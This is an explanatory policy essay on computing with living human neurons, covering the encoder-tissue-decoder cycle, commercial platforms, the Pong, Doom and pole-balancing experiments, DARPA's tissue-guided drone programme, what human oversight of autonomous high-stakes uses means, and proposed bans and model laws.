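# Human-Tissue Computing in Autonomous High-Stakes Uses: The Case for a Ban and the Meaning of Human Oversight

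## What is human-tissue computing?

Human-tissue computing is the use of living human nerve cells, connected to electronics, to process information. A laboratory grows the cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Software sends data to the cells as small electrical pulses and translates their firing into an output, such as a label for an image, a move in a game or, in principle, a command to a motor. Motor control raises the policy question of whether living human neurons should be allowed to steer a machine that can hurt someone when no person decides on the act. The question gained some urgency in 2026, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to solicit designs in which neural tissue steers a drone. Existing systems are much less capable. Of two of the better-documented ones, one tells handwritten zeros from ones and the other looks for food on a simulated six-by-six board.

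The field has several names with slightly different meanings. "Biocomputing" is the broadest and also covers computing with DNA or enzymes. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey by Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses its title phrase only for closed-loop systems, in which the cells' output changes their next input. "Organoid intelligence" refers to work with small three-dimensional clusters of nerve cells.

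### From a donated cell to a command

The process starts with a donor's cell, usually from blood or skin. Chemical factors turn it into an induced pluripotent stem cell, an adult cell that has regained the ability to become almost any cell type. FinalSpark's *Our update on biocomputers* (2025), a newsletter from one of the two companies that rent out such systems, lists four stages: donor cell, pluripotent stem cell, neural stem cell, neuron. Until recently FinalSpark began at the third stage, with ready-made neural stem cells, so the firm that runs the computer may not deal with the donor directly.

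Growing the neurons takes months. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Australian company Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, reports that stem cells take 90 days to become mature neurons. *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026) mentions a year for organoids.

The neurons then live on an electrode array, a chip surface whose electrodes both stimulate them and record their "spikes", the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal each other. Neurons also fire without any input, so the software has to distinguish their responses from constant background activity.

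Zhou and colleagues describe one full cycle in detail. They placed a simulated agent on a small grid, with "food" at a random position and an odour that grew stronger closer to the food. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right.

1. **Encoder.** Conventional software reduces the agent's situation to one of three values: the odour is strongest in front, to the left, or to the right or behind. It converts that value into a pulse rate, which in the best settings lay between 4 pulses per second and a maximum of 40 to 80.
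2. **Firing.** The pulses reach the culture through the electrodes, and the neurons respond with spikes.
3. **Decoder.** More conventional software divides the array into three regions, one for each possible move. It counts the spikes in each region, corrects for how active that region was before the episode began, and picks the move whose region shows the highest relative count.
4. **Action.** The agent moves, and the program scores the result.
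5. **Feedback.** After a good move the program sends five regular bursts at 100 pulses per second. After any other move it sends irregular pulses through randomly chosen electrodes. Then the next cycle begins.

*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme and bases the feedback step on the free energy principle. According to this theory, groups of neurons tend to reduce uncertainty about their input. A predictable pattern therefore works as a reward and an unpredictable one as a punishment, though neither word implies that the cells feel anything.

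The process is slow. At Zhou and colleagues' best settings, a single move works out at two to four seconds, and the feedback lasts twice as long.

The same paper writes the cycle as a chain of three functions:

$$y_t = d(b_t(e(x_t)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $e$ the encoder, $b_t$ what the living network does to the signal, $d$ the decoder and $y_t$ the output. The team held $e$ and $d$ fixed during each trial, but $b$ has a time index because the network changes with every stimulus, with its own responses, and sometimes without any external cause. This is the technology's biggest difference from an artificial neural network, in which an engineer can read and set every connection weight. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, point out that nobody can adjust a biological network's parameters one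 by one, and that the function from input to output is unknown and keeps changing.

Although software handles both the input and the output, the tissue contributes something. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running the loop on culture medium with no neurons in it, and again with the decoder's regions shuffled. In both cases the match between odour and move stayed flat from episode to episode, while in the best configurations with living cells it improved.

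The decoder can also contribute a great deal. Schottlender and colleagues first recorded how a culture responded to known digits and trained their decoder on those recordings. In the best of 55 sessions, all on one culture, the decoder identified 91.9% of the digits correctly before the cells had received any feedback and 95.6% with feedback. To learn what produced a given output of such a machine, a person has to examine the encoder and decoder, both written by people, as well as the neurons.

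### Flat cultures, organoids and the species of the cells

Neurons can grow as a flat layer across the chip or as a neural organoid, a small three-dimensional cluster that reproduces some features of brain tissue. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the organoid branch its name, describes organoids less than half a millimetre across with fewer than 100,000 cells each, roughly a three-millionth of the size of a human brain. Other laboratories have reported diameters of 3 to 5 millimetres. Organoids pack their cells about as densely as a brain does, and around 40% of the nerve fibres in those described in the paper have myelin, the insulating sheath that speeds up signals. Flat cultures have much lower cell density and much less myelin.

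Tissue grown in three dimensions is harder to supply with oxygen and nutrients than a flat layer of cells. An organoid has no blood vessels, and Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, name the lack of circulation as one reason the tissue eventually stops developing and begins to die.

People who write about the field often blur the distinction between flat cultures and organoids. Spichak, for instance, calls the culture that Cortical Labs taught to play the video game *Pong* a "2D brain organoid", although organoids are normally three-dimensional. This confusion would do harm in a statute, because a rule that names only organoids would not cover the flat cultures in the most widely publicised commercial machine.

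Human-tissue computing covers only computing with human cells. Electrodes pick up spikes from rodent neurons just as well, and researchers used rat cultures for such work before human stem-cell lines became common. *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that the 2022 *Pong* experiment used both human and mouse cells. A drone steered by rat or insect neurons would raise the same worries about reliability and control but would involve no human donor. Arguments for a ban based on control would therefore apply equally to that drone, but arguments based on human origin would not.

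### The CL1 and the Neuroplatform

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a self-contained box that holds the chip, the life support and the computing hardware. The company says the CL1 keeps neurons alive for up to six months and that users can connect cameras and actuators to it. The list price is about $35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* (March 2026). In 2025, units bought thirty at a time cost $20,000 each, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*.

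Customers who don't want to keep cells alive themselves can rent access to Cortical Labs' machines, which run code the customers write in a browser or in the programming language Python. The only source for the rental price, RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026), is weak. It gives about $2,170 a month for one unit, and around $1,600 each for ten units over six months.

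The number of neurons in a CL1 is hard to establish. Tom's Hardware gives 200,000. Schottlender and colleagues, who ran their digit experiment on a rented unit, give about 800,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million for a rack of twenty, which is also 800,000 each. RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says both figures are in circulation for that rack. The company's product page gives no figure. The higher figure is better sourced because it appears in a technical paper by people who used the machine, though they probably took it from the manufacturer and didn't count. The discrepancy hardly matters when compared with the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, but it would matter for a law that set a threshold by cell number.

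The energy claims need similar care. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports the company's figure of about 25 watts per CL1, while the chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, has said the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator. A calculator runs on a tiny fraction of a watt, so the comparison could hold at most for the cells without their life support. The twenty-unit rack went into operation at the National University of Singapore in August 2026. Tom's Hardware reported plans for 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore.

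FinalSpark, based in Vevey, Switzerland, rents out time on organoids that stay in its laboratory. As Jordan and colleagues described it in 2024, its Neuroplatform has four electrode arrays with four organoids each, so it holds sixteen at a time. Each organoid is about half a millimetre wide and sits on eight electrodes. In its newsletter, FinalSpark says only that an organoid contains "thousands of neurons".

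The organoids can survive for years in storage but die sooner on electrodes. The 2024 paper gives a lifetime on electrodes of over 100 days, and the newsletter reports a new record of seven months, up from three. Replacing a dead organoid interrupts the service for about an hour. FinalSpark's *Instant Access to Human Neurons* lists a starting price for universities of $1,000 a month plus a $1,000 set-up fee, which gives one user access to four shared organoids. Selected projects pay nothing, and industrial customers get an individual quote. Users also work through Python, at any hour and from anywhere.

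On both platforms, then, the processor dies within months, and whatever the culture has learned is lost. A technician puts in another, but it is not a copy, because no two organoids behave the same way, as Agarwal notes. Talavera and Ulmann link organoids to the idea of "mortal" computers, in which hardware and software are inseparable and unique to one system.

### High-stakes uses and the person in between

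Cortical Labs presents the CL1 mainly as a tool for drug testing and brain research, although its cloud page also lists "security protocols" as a possible field of use. Talavera and Ulmann think systems this unpredictable are unsuitable for critical tasks that require accuracy. The debate about a ban concerns what happens if someone uses one for such a task anyway, or if the technology improves.

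An autonomous high-stakes application is a use in which a system's output can cause serious harm to life, liberty or essential services without a person first deciding whether to act on it. Examples include an autonomous weapon that selects a target and fires at it, an implanted pump that sets its own drug dose, and a car that controls its own braking. A program whose output keeps an arrested person in a cell also qualifies, because loss of liberty is a serious harm. The definition is not limited to systems that use neurons, and all four examples could run on silicon.

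The phrase "no person deciding in between" needs clarifying, as the detention case shows. Suppose an encoder turns an arrested person's file into pulses and the decoder has two outputs, hold and release.

In one version, a custody officer has to approve each hold, and the person goes home if the officer doesn't sign. In another, the hold takes effect automatically and the officer has an hour to veto it, so the person stays in the cell if the officer is busy or asleep. In a third, nobody at the station has a say, and the first person to review the case is a judge on Monday morning, after a weekend in custody.

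Writers on weapons often label these arrangements "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The loop in those phrases is the path from sensor to action, not the closed loop between neurons and software, which can run in any of the three arrangements.

The judge-on-Monday version is clearly an autonomous high-stakes application. The version with a signature is not, provided that the officer really decides and doesn't just sign whatever appears on the screen. People will disagree about the veto. An unused veto looks the same whether the officer studied the file and agreed or never opened it, so on a strict reading nobody decided. An hour is enough time to read a file, but a braking car allows only a fraction of a second, so a driver's veto may exist on paper but be impossible to use.

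### Two kinds of oversight

Proposals about biocomputing often call for "oversight", which covers two activities done by different people at different times. Research oversight is the review of how laboratories obtain, grow and use tissue, usually by an ethics committee. Operational oversight is the supervision of what a deployed system does by a responsible person, such as the custody officer in the example.

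Nearly all existing oversight in this field is of the first kind. Spichak reports that Thomas Hartung's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has an ethicist sit in on all its meetings so that questions about privacy or consciousness come up before they turn into problems. Lena Smirnova, also at Johns Hopkins, is working on review boards and protocols like those for animal research. According to Agarwal, these could limit the age of an organoid or the experiments researchers may run on it.

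Both companies also monitor their cultures closely, but this is not operational oversight. Cortical Labs says it continuously monitors neural health and performance. FinalSpark's software alerts an on-site operator when the culture medium overflows or forms bubbles. That operator looks after the tissue and has no reason to know what a customer's decoder does with the spikes.

Neither kind of oversight can replace the other. An ethics committee that approves a cell line doesn't monitor the machine the cells later control, and an operator who can stop that machine can't tell whether the donor consented to this use of their cells. If a law required "human oversight" of biocomputing without specifying which kind, a company could comply by appointing a committee and let the deployed machine run unattended.

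## What can it do now, and what do armed forces want from it?

Researchers have tested neurons on chips mostly with video games and small recognition tasks. Scores usually rose with training, though from a low level, and the gains didn't last in the studies that checked. DARPA is looking for much more capable neural processors that can play *Ms. Pac-Man* like a practised human, still play that well three days later, and guide a drone to the source of a smell.

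### *Pong* with human and mouse neurons

The experiment that made the field famous appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Neuron*. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe DishBrain, a flat culture of about a million human or 800,000 mouse cells that moved the paddle in a simplified *Pong*. (The word "sentience" in the title started a dispute of its own.)

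Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The electrode used indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, indicated its horizontal position. Neural firing in one part of the array moved the paddle up, and firing in another part moved it down. As in the later food-finding experiment, the culture received regular pulses after a success and irregular pulses after a failure. After a miss, the ball also restarted in a random direction.

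A session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the other fifteen. The main experiment comprised 399 sessions, 138 of them with human cells and 101 with mouse cells. The other 160 were controls of three kinds:

- arrays that held culture medium and no cells;
- living cultures that moved the paddle but got no information about the ball;
- a program that moved the paddle with random noise.

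Rallies grew longer over the session only when living cells received the ball's position. Human cultures began worse than the controls and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures. The statistics are strong, but the sessions came from only 11 human and 9 mouse cultures. Play was also modest, and the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long.

A second experiment of 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. After a miss, some cultures got irregular pulses, some got silence, and for others the ball bounced back and play went on. Only the cultures that got irregular pulses improved over the session, so information about the ball's position was not enough on its own.

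The cultures did not reliably retain their improvement from one day to the next and appeared to start again with each session. Kagan and colleagues attributed this to their use of cortical neurons, which don't specialise in long-term memory. A machine built on such a culture would need retraining before every use.

A rising score is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a December 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a hydrogel, a nonliving water-filled material, improved at *Pong* when researchers wired it into the game. Kagan and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem by running the game on living kidney-derived cells that produce no electrical spikes, and they found no improvement.

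Cortical Labs, which built DishBrain, has since compared its cultures with three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, a form of artificial intelligence that learns from reward by trial and error. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) gave each algorithm 70 rallies of training, because an average culture played about 69 in 20 minutes. With this much training, the algorithms played worse than the cultures.

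The allowance produces this result. Software can play a simulated game far faster than real time and for as long as its owner likes, and algorithms of this type have beaten human experts at numerous Atari games, according to the paper itself. The finding is relevant to tasks where experience is scarce, such as adapting a robot to an unfamiliar place within minutes, but it doesn't make neurons the better choice for a task that engineers can simulate in advance.

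### Organoids that sort vowels and balance a pole

In 2023 a team led by Feng Guo at Indiana University Bloomington described Brainoware, a system that uses a human brain organoid as a "reservoir", in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature Electronics*. In reservoir computing, a signal passes through a medium that responds in a complicated way and briefly retains traces of earlier signals. Engineers train an output layer to read the medium's response instead of programming the medium itself. Guo explains in a conference abstract that silicon hardware provides Brainoware's input layer and trained output layer, with the organoid between them.

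After training, Brainoware recognised vowel sounds with 78% accuracy, according to Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths*. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review, puts its accuracy before training at about 51%. The system could also predict the course of a nonlinear equation. ScienceAlert's *Scientists built a functional computer with human brain tissue* reports that Brainoware was slightly less accurate than a pure hardware system.

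A flat electrode array touches only the surface of a round organoid, so most of the tissue cannot directly receive or send signals. Organoids are also harder and more expensive to grow than flat cultures. Most chips in this field therefore still use flat cultures, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, although the review predicts that organoids will process and store more information.

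Robbins and colleagues gave organoids a task closer to steering. The organoids had to move a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole upright, much as a person balances a ruler on an open palm. A small lapse ended the attempt, so they had to keep correcting. The study later appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cell Reports* in February 2026. Its organoids came from mouse stem cells, so it shows what neural tissue can do but is not direct evidence about human tissue.

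For each organoid, the researchers stimulated individual neurons and recorded which others responded. They then chose two neurons to receive the pole's angle and two whose firing would push the cart. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. Training usually ran for 15 minutes, followed by 45 minutes of rest. The organoid received training pulses only between attempts, and only when its average performance over the last five attempts had dropped below its average over the last twenty.

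The team compared three kinds of training. In the first, the organoid got no pulses. In the second, the pulses went to five neurons in random combinations. In the third, a reinforcement learning program chose which pair of neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had preceded better attempts.

The preprint covers 16 organoids, 38 experiments and more than 125 hours of recording. The team set the benchmark for proficiency at the top 1% of results from the best random controller. Organoids reached it in 22.8% of training cycles with the coach, 4.4% with random pulses and 2.3% with none. In one experiment, the balancing time rose from 10 seconds to more than 60.

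UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), the university's announcement of the published study, reports success rates of 46% with coached training and 4.5% with random training. The rate for coached training is double that in the preprint, while the rate for random training is nearly the same. In both versions, coaching helped a great deal, but coached organoids still failed more often than they succeeded. Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* adds that the organoids didn't keep the skill for long.

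### *Doom*

Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reports that in February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. The company published a video and code, not a peer-reviewed study, so this result deserves less weight than the other three results.

The work began at a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University. According to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*, Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience of biocomputing, got Doom running in about a week. The system plays better than a program that fires at random, but it still loses a lot. In a video that R&D World quotes, Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs compares its play to a beginner's.

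Cole combined the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and the combination outperformed the algorithm alone, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. This suggests that the neurons contributed something, but how much is uncertain. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) reports Cole's own warning that the decoder may learn to play without the neurons.

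The demonstration shows how quickly a newcomer can now connect human neurons to a new task. It shows very little about weapons, even though the game is a shooting game. A decoder turns the neurons' firing into "shoot" the same way it turns it into "paddle up", and neither command is harder for the cells or more meaningful to them than the other.

### Neurons that have already steered machines

Linking neurons to a vehicle is an old idea. Robbins and colleagues mention early work in which researchers used the balance circuits of a lamprey, a jawless fish, to control a robot. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes how DeMarse and colleagues used a flat culture of neurons to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft, and how Potter and colleagues connected cultures to robots they called "hybrots".

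Human organoids have now been part of such a loop too. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes an experiment that linked them to a four-legged robot on a course with upright obstacles. When the robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres ahead, the robot sent an alert over Wi-Fi, and laboratory equipment shone a fixed pattern of blue light on the organoid. The tissue's activity was then meant to feed back into the robot's movements. Because conventional electronics had already detected the obstacle, the organoid received only a signal that something was in the way.

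### What DARPA has asked for

Defence and intelligence agencies have been interested in this research for some years. In 2023 Monash University, one of the institutions behind the *Pong* experiment, received an Australian intelligence grant. The most detailed statement of what a military wants is DARPA's *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026), a call for proposals posted on 1 May 2026.

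DARPA plans to spend $36 million on five to seven awards over two phases, the first lasting 18 months and the second 14. Some teams will work on "architecture", a biological processing unit that learns more and forgets less. Others will work on "action", connecting such a unit to a biological smell sensor and a drone. A third phase of ten months would merge the best results into one system, but DARPA hasn't opened it for proposals and the $36 million doesn't cover it.

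| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* score | over 2,200 | over 16,000 |
| Memory after training stops | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Energy the tissue may use | 10 mWh a day | 10 mWh a day |
| Chemicals to detect at one part per million | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy in telling them apart | over 70% | over 90% |
| Time to find a source up to 50 metres away | 15 minutes, with one chemical | 5 minutes, with two chemicals |

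Random play scores about 310 in the game, and people average about 16,000 after two hours of practice. The first target is about 12% of the way from the random score to the human average. The second target, due little more than a year later, is to match the human average.

Speed may be an obstacle. The game will run at its normal pace, but a single move took two to four seconds in the food-finding experiment by Cortical Labs and Honda. But neurons needn't be that slow. DishBrain's electronics responded to a spike with a new stimulus in about five milliseconds.

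The memory target addresses the weakness that Kagan and colleagues found. A team may train its tissue for any length of time, but must then keep it out of the training environment for a full day, or three days in the second phase, before the tissue plays again. DARPA will accept a high enough score even from a team that misses the memory target. It writes in the solicitation that neural cultures "do not have learning nor memory in the traditional sense", and uses "learning" to mean only that the tissue receives information about a situation and produces output that changes the situation in the desired direction.

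The tissue only has to supply directions such as forward, back, left and right, while existing flight or driving systems can handle the rest. The drone may fly or drive and should be able to carry at least ten pounds. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026), revised on 12 May, requires the core information directing the drone to come from the tissue but allows an ordinary computer to translate the firing into commands. Teams will have to supply data showing that the tissue generates the output. One questioner proposed a test that would keep the decoder fixed and replace the tissue with lifeless material, and DARPA left open whether it would run one.

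The programme does not require human tissue. Contractors can use flat cultures grown from human stem cells, organoids, or cells from rodents or insects, but not computing inside a live animal or silicon chips that imitate neurons. A contractor could therefore meet every target in the programme without using human cells, and a ban that covered only human tissue would not stop that work.

DARPA's two documents differ on where the tissue has to be. The solicitation requires the sensor and the processing unit to be on board the drone to meet the navigation target, but the FAQ allows the unit to sit elsewhere and communicate by radio, though DARPA will favour designs that carry it. DARPA may intend to allow remote tissue during development and require it on board for the test, but neither document explains the difference. Carrying the tissue would be demanding because it has to stay alive in the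 field, and no technician may feed it by hand during a demonstration.

DARPA expected to hear oral proposals in mid-July 2026, and the first demonstrations are due 16 months after contracts start. If contracts start in autumn 2026, the programme's first tissue-guided drone will have its official test in early 2028.

### Why low power attracts armed forces

According to DARPA's *O-Circuit* page, the reason for the programme is that modern AI needs a lot of electricity, and troops far from a base have little and can't easily get more. In the solicitation, DARPA singles out the energy used in training and compares it with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, uses even less energy, less than 6 milliwatt-hours a day, according to DARPA figures in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers eye insect brain-level computing*.

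A second reason is that an enemy may jam radio signals. DARPA wants biological computing to outperform silicon in these "electronically contested" places. A drone that can't count on a radio link has to do its own computing, and a distant supervisor may not be able to reach it.

The target of 10 milliwatt-hours a day comes from the human brain. A question in the FAQ refers to a DARPA workshop at which the agency scaled the brain's consumption down to a culture of about two million neurons. With 86 billion neurons in a brain, the arithmetic works:

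$$20\ \text{W} \times 24\ \text{h} \times \frac{2 \times 10^{6}}{86 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.011\ \text{Wh} = 11\ \text{mWh}$$

Spread over a day, 10 milliwatt-hours is an average of about 0.4 milliwatts. The limit covers only the nutrients the tissue consumes. DARPA requires teams to report the power used by incubators, gas supply and electrodes, but doesn't limit it.

This omission is large, since a CL1 draws about 25 watts by its maker's figure, or 600 watt-hours a day, which is 60,000 times the target. A team could therefore meet the target with a machine that drains a battery as fast as a CL1 does. An aerial drone that lifts ten pounds uses far more power for its rotors than for its computer, so reducing the computer's power use would matter more for a sensor that sits in one place for weeks.

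Neuromorphic chips, which are made of silicon but imitate the way neurons signal, run on milliwatts and, unlike tissue, need no life support. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* names IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi as examples, and argues that such chips would need kilowatts or even megawatts to match the complexity of a human cortex. That argument favours tissue only at a size far beyond anything O-Circuit plans to build.

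Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that neuromorphic hardware currently outperforms living tissue on scale and robustness. Two of them work for Cortical Labs, so they have no obvious reason to understate what tissue can do.

The better argument for tissue is that it might learn on site from few examples, without a data centre. The *Pong* comparison gives this some support. Nobody has yet shown such learning in a task as complex as following a smell outdoors, where the wind keeps shifting the trail.

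### Navigation and detection, not attack

None of O-Circuit's goals involves choosing or attacking a target. The tissue has to identify a chemical and supply a direction. A drone that only finds the source of a smell is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here.

The suggested chemicals make the military interest plain. They include ingredients for explosives and harmless stand-ins for chemical weapons, along with pesticides, food odours and the additives that make natural gas smell. A drone that follows such trails could find a gas leak or a buried bomb. It could also lead a weapon to a bomb workshop if someone added the weapon and a rule for using it, though O-Circuit funds neither.

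When asked whether there was a path from the programme to soldiers in the field, DARPA said that it is always interested in such a transition but has "no concrete transition plans at this moment", and that what happens will depend on progress. It told another questioner that it does not seek to build a brain.

DARPA discusses ethics in one paragraph of the solicitation. It describes the planned systems as "still far removed from natural brains" but acknowledges that the growing field could raise ethical concerns. Proposals should therefore identify any key bioethical issues in their approach, and the chosen teams must update that assessment as the work goes on.

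Experiments on animals need approval from the team's animal care committee and then from a US Army review office. Experiments on neurons from a commercial human stem-cell line don't trigger the Army's review, because no animal is involved. These rules cover research, and the ethics paragraph doesn't require a team to describe who would supervise the drone or how that person could stop it.

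## Who has proposed to prohibit what?

Based on a limited search, no government or treaty body appears to have proposed a ban specific to computing with living nerve tissue. The only explicit call for a worldwide ban on military use of biocomputers is an online post by a private campaigner. The post does not distinguish between machines that act alone and machines whose every output a person approves. Other writers on the tissue have not proposed a ban on autonomous use either.

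The campaigner's post proposes confining biocomputing to regulated research worldwide. After the data-centre operator DayOne announced in March 2026 that it would build facilities with Cortical Labs' machines, the same campaigner called for an immediate moratorium on neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure. *Organoid Intelligence Law* (Elrakhawi, 2026) is the most legally detailed proposal. It is a self-published model law, a set of draft articles for parliaments to adopt, and has no institutional backing.

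Academic writers are more cautious. *Brains in a Dish* (Marshall, 2025) briefly introduces the field to readers of the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*. *The ethics and governance of sentient AI* is a white paper on healthcare from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) sets out the ethical commitments of the people building the technology.

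Three larger groups have looked at organoid research as a whole. In November 2025, 17 scientists and bioethicists from five countries published a joint call in *Science*, according to *As brain organoids grow increasingly complex*, a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A conference in California that month led to the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, published in September 2026. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) makes nine recommendations.

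| Source and standing | What it would prohibit | Who and what it covers | Exceptions | Military or autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner's first post (private individual) | Deployment outside research | Commercial, military and consumer uses, worldwide | Regulated research | Bans military deployment; nothing on autonomy |
| Campaigner's 2026 post (private individual) | Neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure, for now | Companies that build or run it | Regulated research | No clause |
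| Elrakhawi (self-published, one author) | Sale of human neural tissue | Any country that adopts the law | Commercial use under licence | Donors may veto military use; no ban on autonomy |
| Marshall (explainer in a law school journal) | Nothing | Organoid computing | None needed | Warns of militarisation; no clause |
| UNU-CRIS (academic white paper, not UN policy) | Nothing | Healthcare | None needed | No military clause |
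| Hartung and colleagues (review by researchers in the field) | Nothing yet; restrictions on complex organoids are a topic for talks | Organoid research and computing | None stated | No clause |
| Call in *Science*, via Lifeboat Foundation (17 experts) | Nothing reported | Organoid research worldwide | None reported | None reported |
| Asilomar Conference (expert meeting, no legal powers) | Nothing now | Organoid research worldwide | None needed | Bioweapons only |
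| Nuffield Council on Bioethics (advisory body) | Supply of tissue to foreign projects that UK law or ethics would rule out | UK tissue banks | None stated | No clause in its recommendations |

### What a ban on deployment would cover

The campaigner is sure that someone should act before an industry forms, but much less sure that a global ban is the right measure. The campaigner justifies the ban on the grounds that future tissue might be conscious and that an established industry is hard to close. Because this justification doesn't depend on reliability or human control, the ban would apply equally to a weapon and to a paid service that sorts vowel sounds.

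The proposed wording refers to biological computing systems. That would include flat cultures and mouse neurons as well as human organoids, so a contractor could not avoid the ban by using cells from another species. The supporting argument, however, is mostly about human brain cells.

The exception for research is hard to apply because research in this field often depends on commercial services. The digit experiment on the CL1 ran on a rented unit, and FinalSpark rents organoids to universities. A strict ban on commercialisation would end both arrangements, and laboratories would have to build their own machines.

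It is also unclear whether the proposal would cover public services. A police force that built its own biocomputer to decide whom to hold in custody is not obviously a commercial, military or consumer user. But the campaigner also wants biocomputers confined to research, which would rule out the police use. Whether that use was banned would therefore depend on which part of the proposal a legislator copied into the statute.

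DARPA's O-Circuit programme would be a difficult case for the same reason. It is military, but it funds research and demonstrations. A regulator who read "deployment" narrowly could let contractors fly a neuron-guided drone on a test range and wait to intervene until the armed forces put it into service.

The 2026 moratorium proposal is narrower and doesn't mention the military. It also includes steps that need no new law. Regulators would state on the record whether their powers cover the commercial use of human neural tissue for computing, donors would be told that their cells may end up in a data centre, and DayOne's investors and banks would be briefed on the ethical and regulatory risks.

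### Tissue sales, donor vetoes and synapse counts

Elrakhawi's model law contains the strongest legal language of these texts, but much of it regulates commercial use rather than forbidding it. Article 1 voids any contract for the sale of human neural tissue. Companies may still use organoids commercially under a licence if they pay at least 5% of the net profit from derived products into a fund for donors and research.

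The article also defines organoid intelligence as computing with three-dimensional tissue, which leaves out flat cultures such as those in the CL1.

Under Article 2 of the draft, donors or their heirs may withdraw consent at any time and may veto military use of their "cognitive patterns". The draft defines such a pattern as a reproducible sequence of firing, a configuration of connections, or an output that the organoid generates.

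This gives an individual donor real power, but it would not keep neurons out of weapons. An army would need only one donor who doesn't object, because stem cells multiply in culture and one person's cells could supply many machines.

The model law also sorts organoids into three tiers. Tier One covers organoids that retain nothing they learn, which need only ordinary laboratory oversight. Tier Two covers those that adapt and solve problems reproducibly, and their operators need a licence and a safety certificate. An organoid enters Tier Three if it has more than ten million active synapses, the connections between neurons, or if it shows a fast coordinated rhythm across regions for more than a minute. Tier Three organoids require continuous ethical monitoring and "restricted deployment authorization", which the draft does not explain.

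A threshold of ten million synapses is low. An organoid with 100,000 neurons would reach it with an average of 100 synapses per neuron, and neurons in a mature brain have thousands. But for anyone worried about weapons or detention, the larger weakness is that the tiers depend on the tissue and not on its use. A small organoid that steered a weapon could stay in Tier Two and avoid the restrictions that would apply to a larger one playing *Pong*.

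Some of the draft's other rules concern harm to people. If an organoid system fails, Elrakhawi would presume the developer was at fault and make developers, research institutions and infrastructure providers jointly liable. For 36 months after deployment, developers would also be liable for changes the system makes to itself, unless an independent audit clears the design. A regulator could order the shutdown of a supervised trial within four hours of detecting an ethical breach, or twelve at most. These rules would help victims claim compensation and might make companies more careful, but none requires a person to decide before the system acts.

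The drafting is also careless. The chapter on crimes describes fines of up to ten million dollars or a percentage of revenue, while Article 4 makes ten million the minimum. The reference list dates a well-known 2019 organoid paper by Trujillo and colleagues to 2023. A legislator could take ideas from the text, such as the donor's veto, but should not treat the text as evidence of what lawyers or states accept.

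### Warnings without prohibitions

Marshall writes that no country has governance rules dedicated to the ethical development of organoid intelligence, and that its commercialisation and militarisation are rapidly becoming an "imminent reality". Marshall suggests that existing rules on stem cells and human research subjects, and consent forms for blood and tissue donation, may need another look, but does not call for a ban on military use.

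Her article is a sign that lawyers have noticed the subject, but weak evidence that military use is near. She supports both of her claims with the same page of an article by Kataoka and colleagues. She also mistakenly describes the Swiss company FinalSpark as Swedish and the flat *Pong* cultures as organoids.

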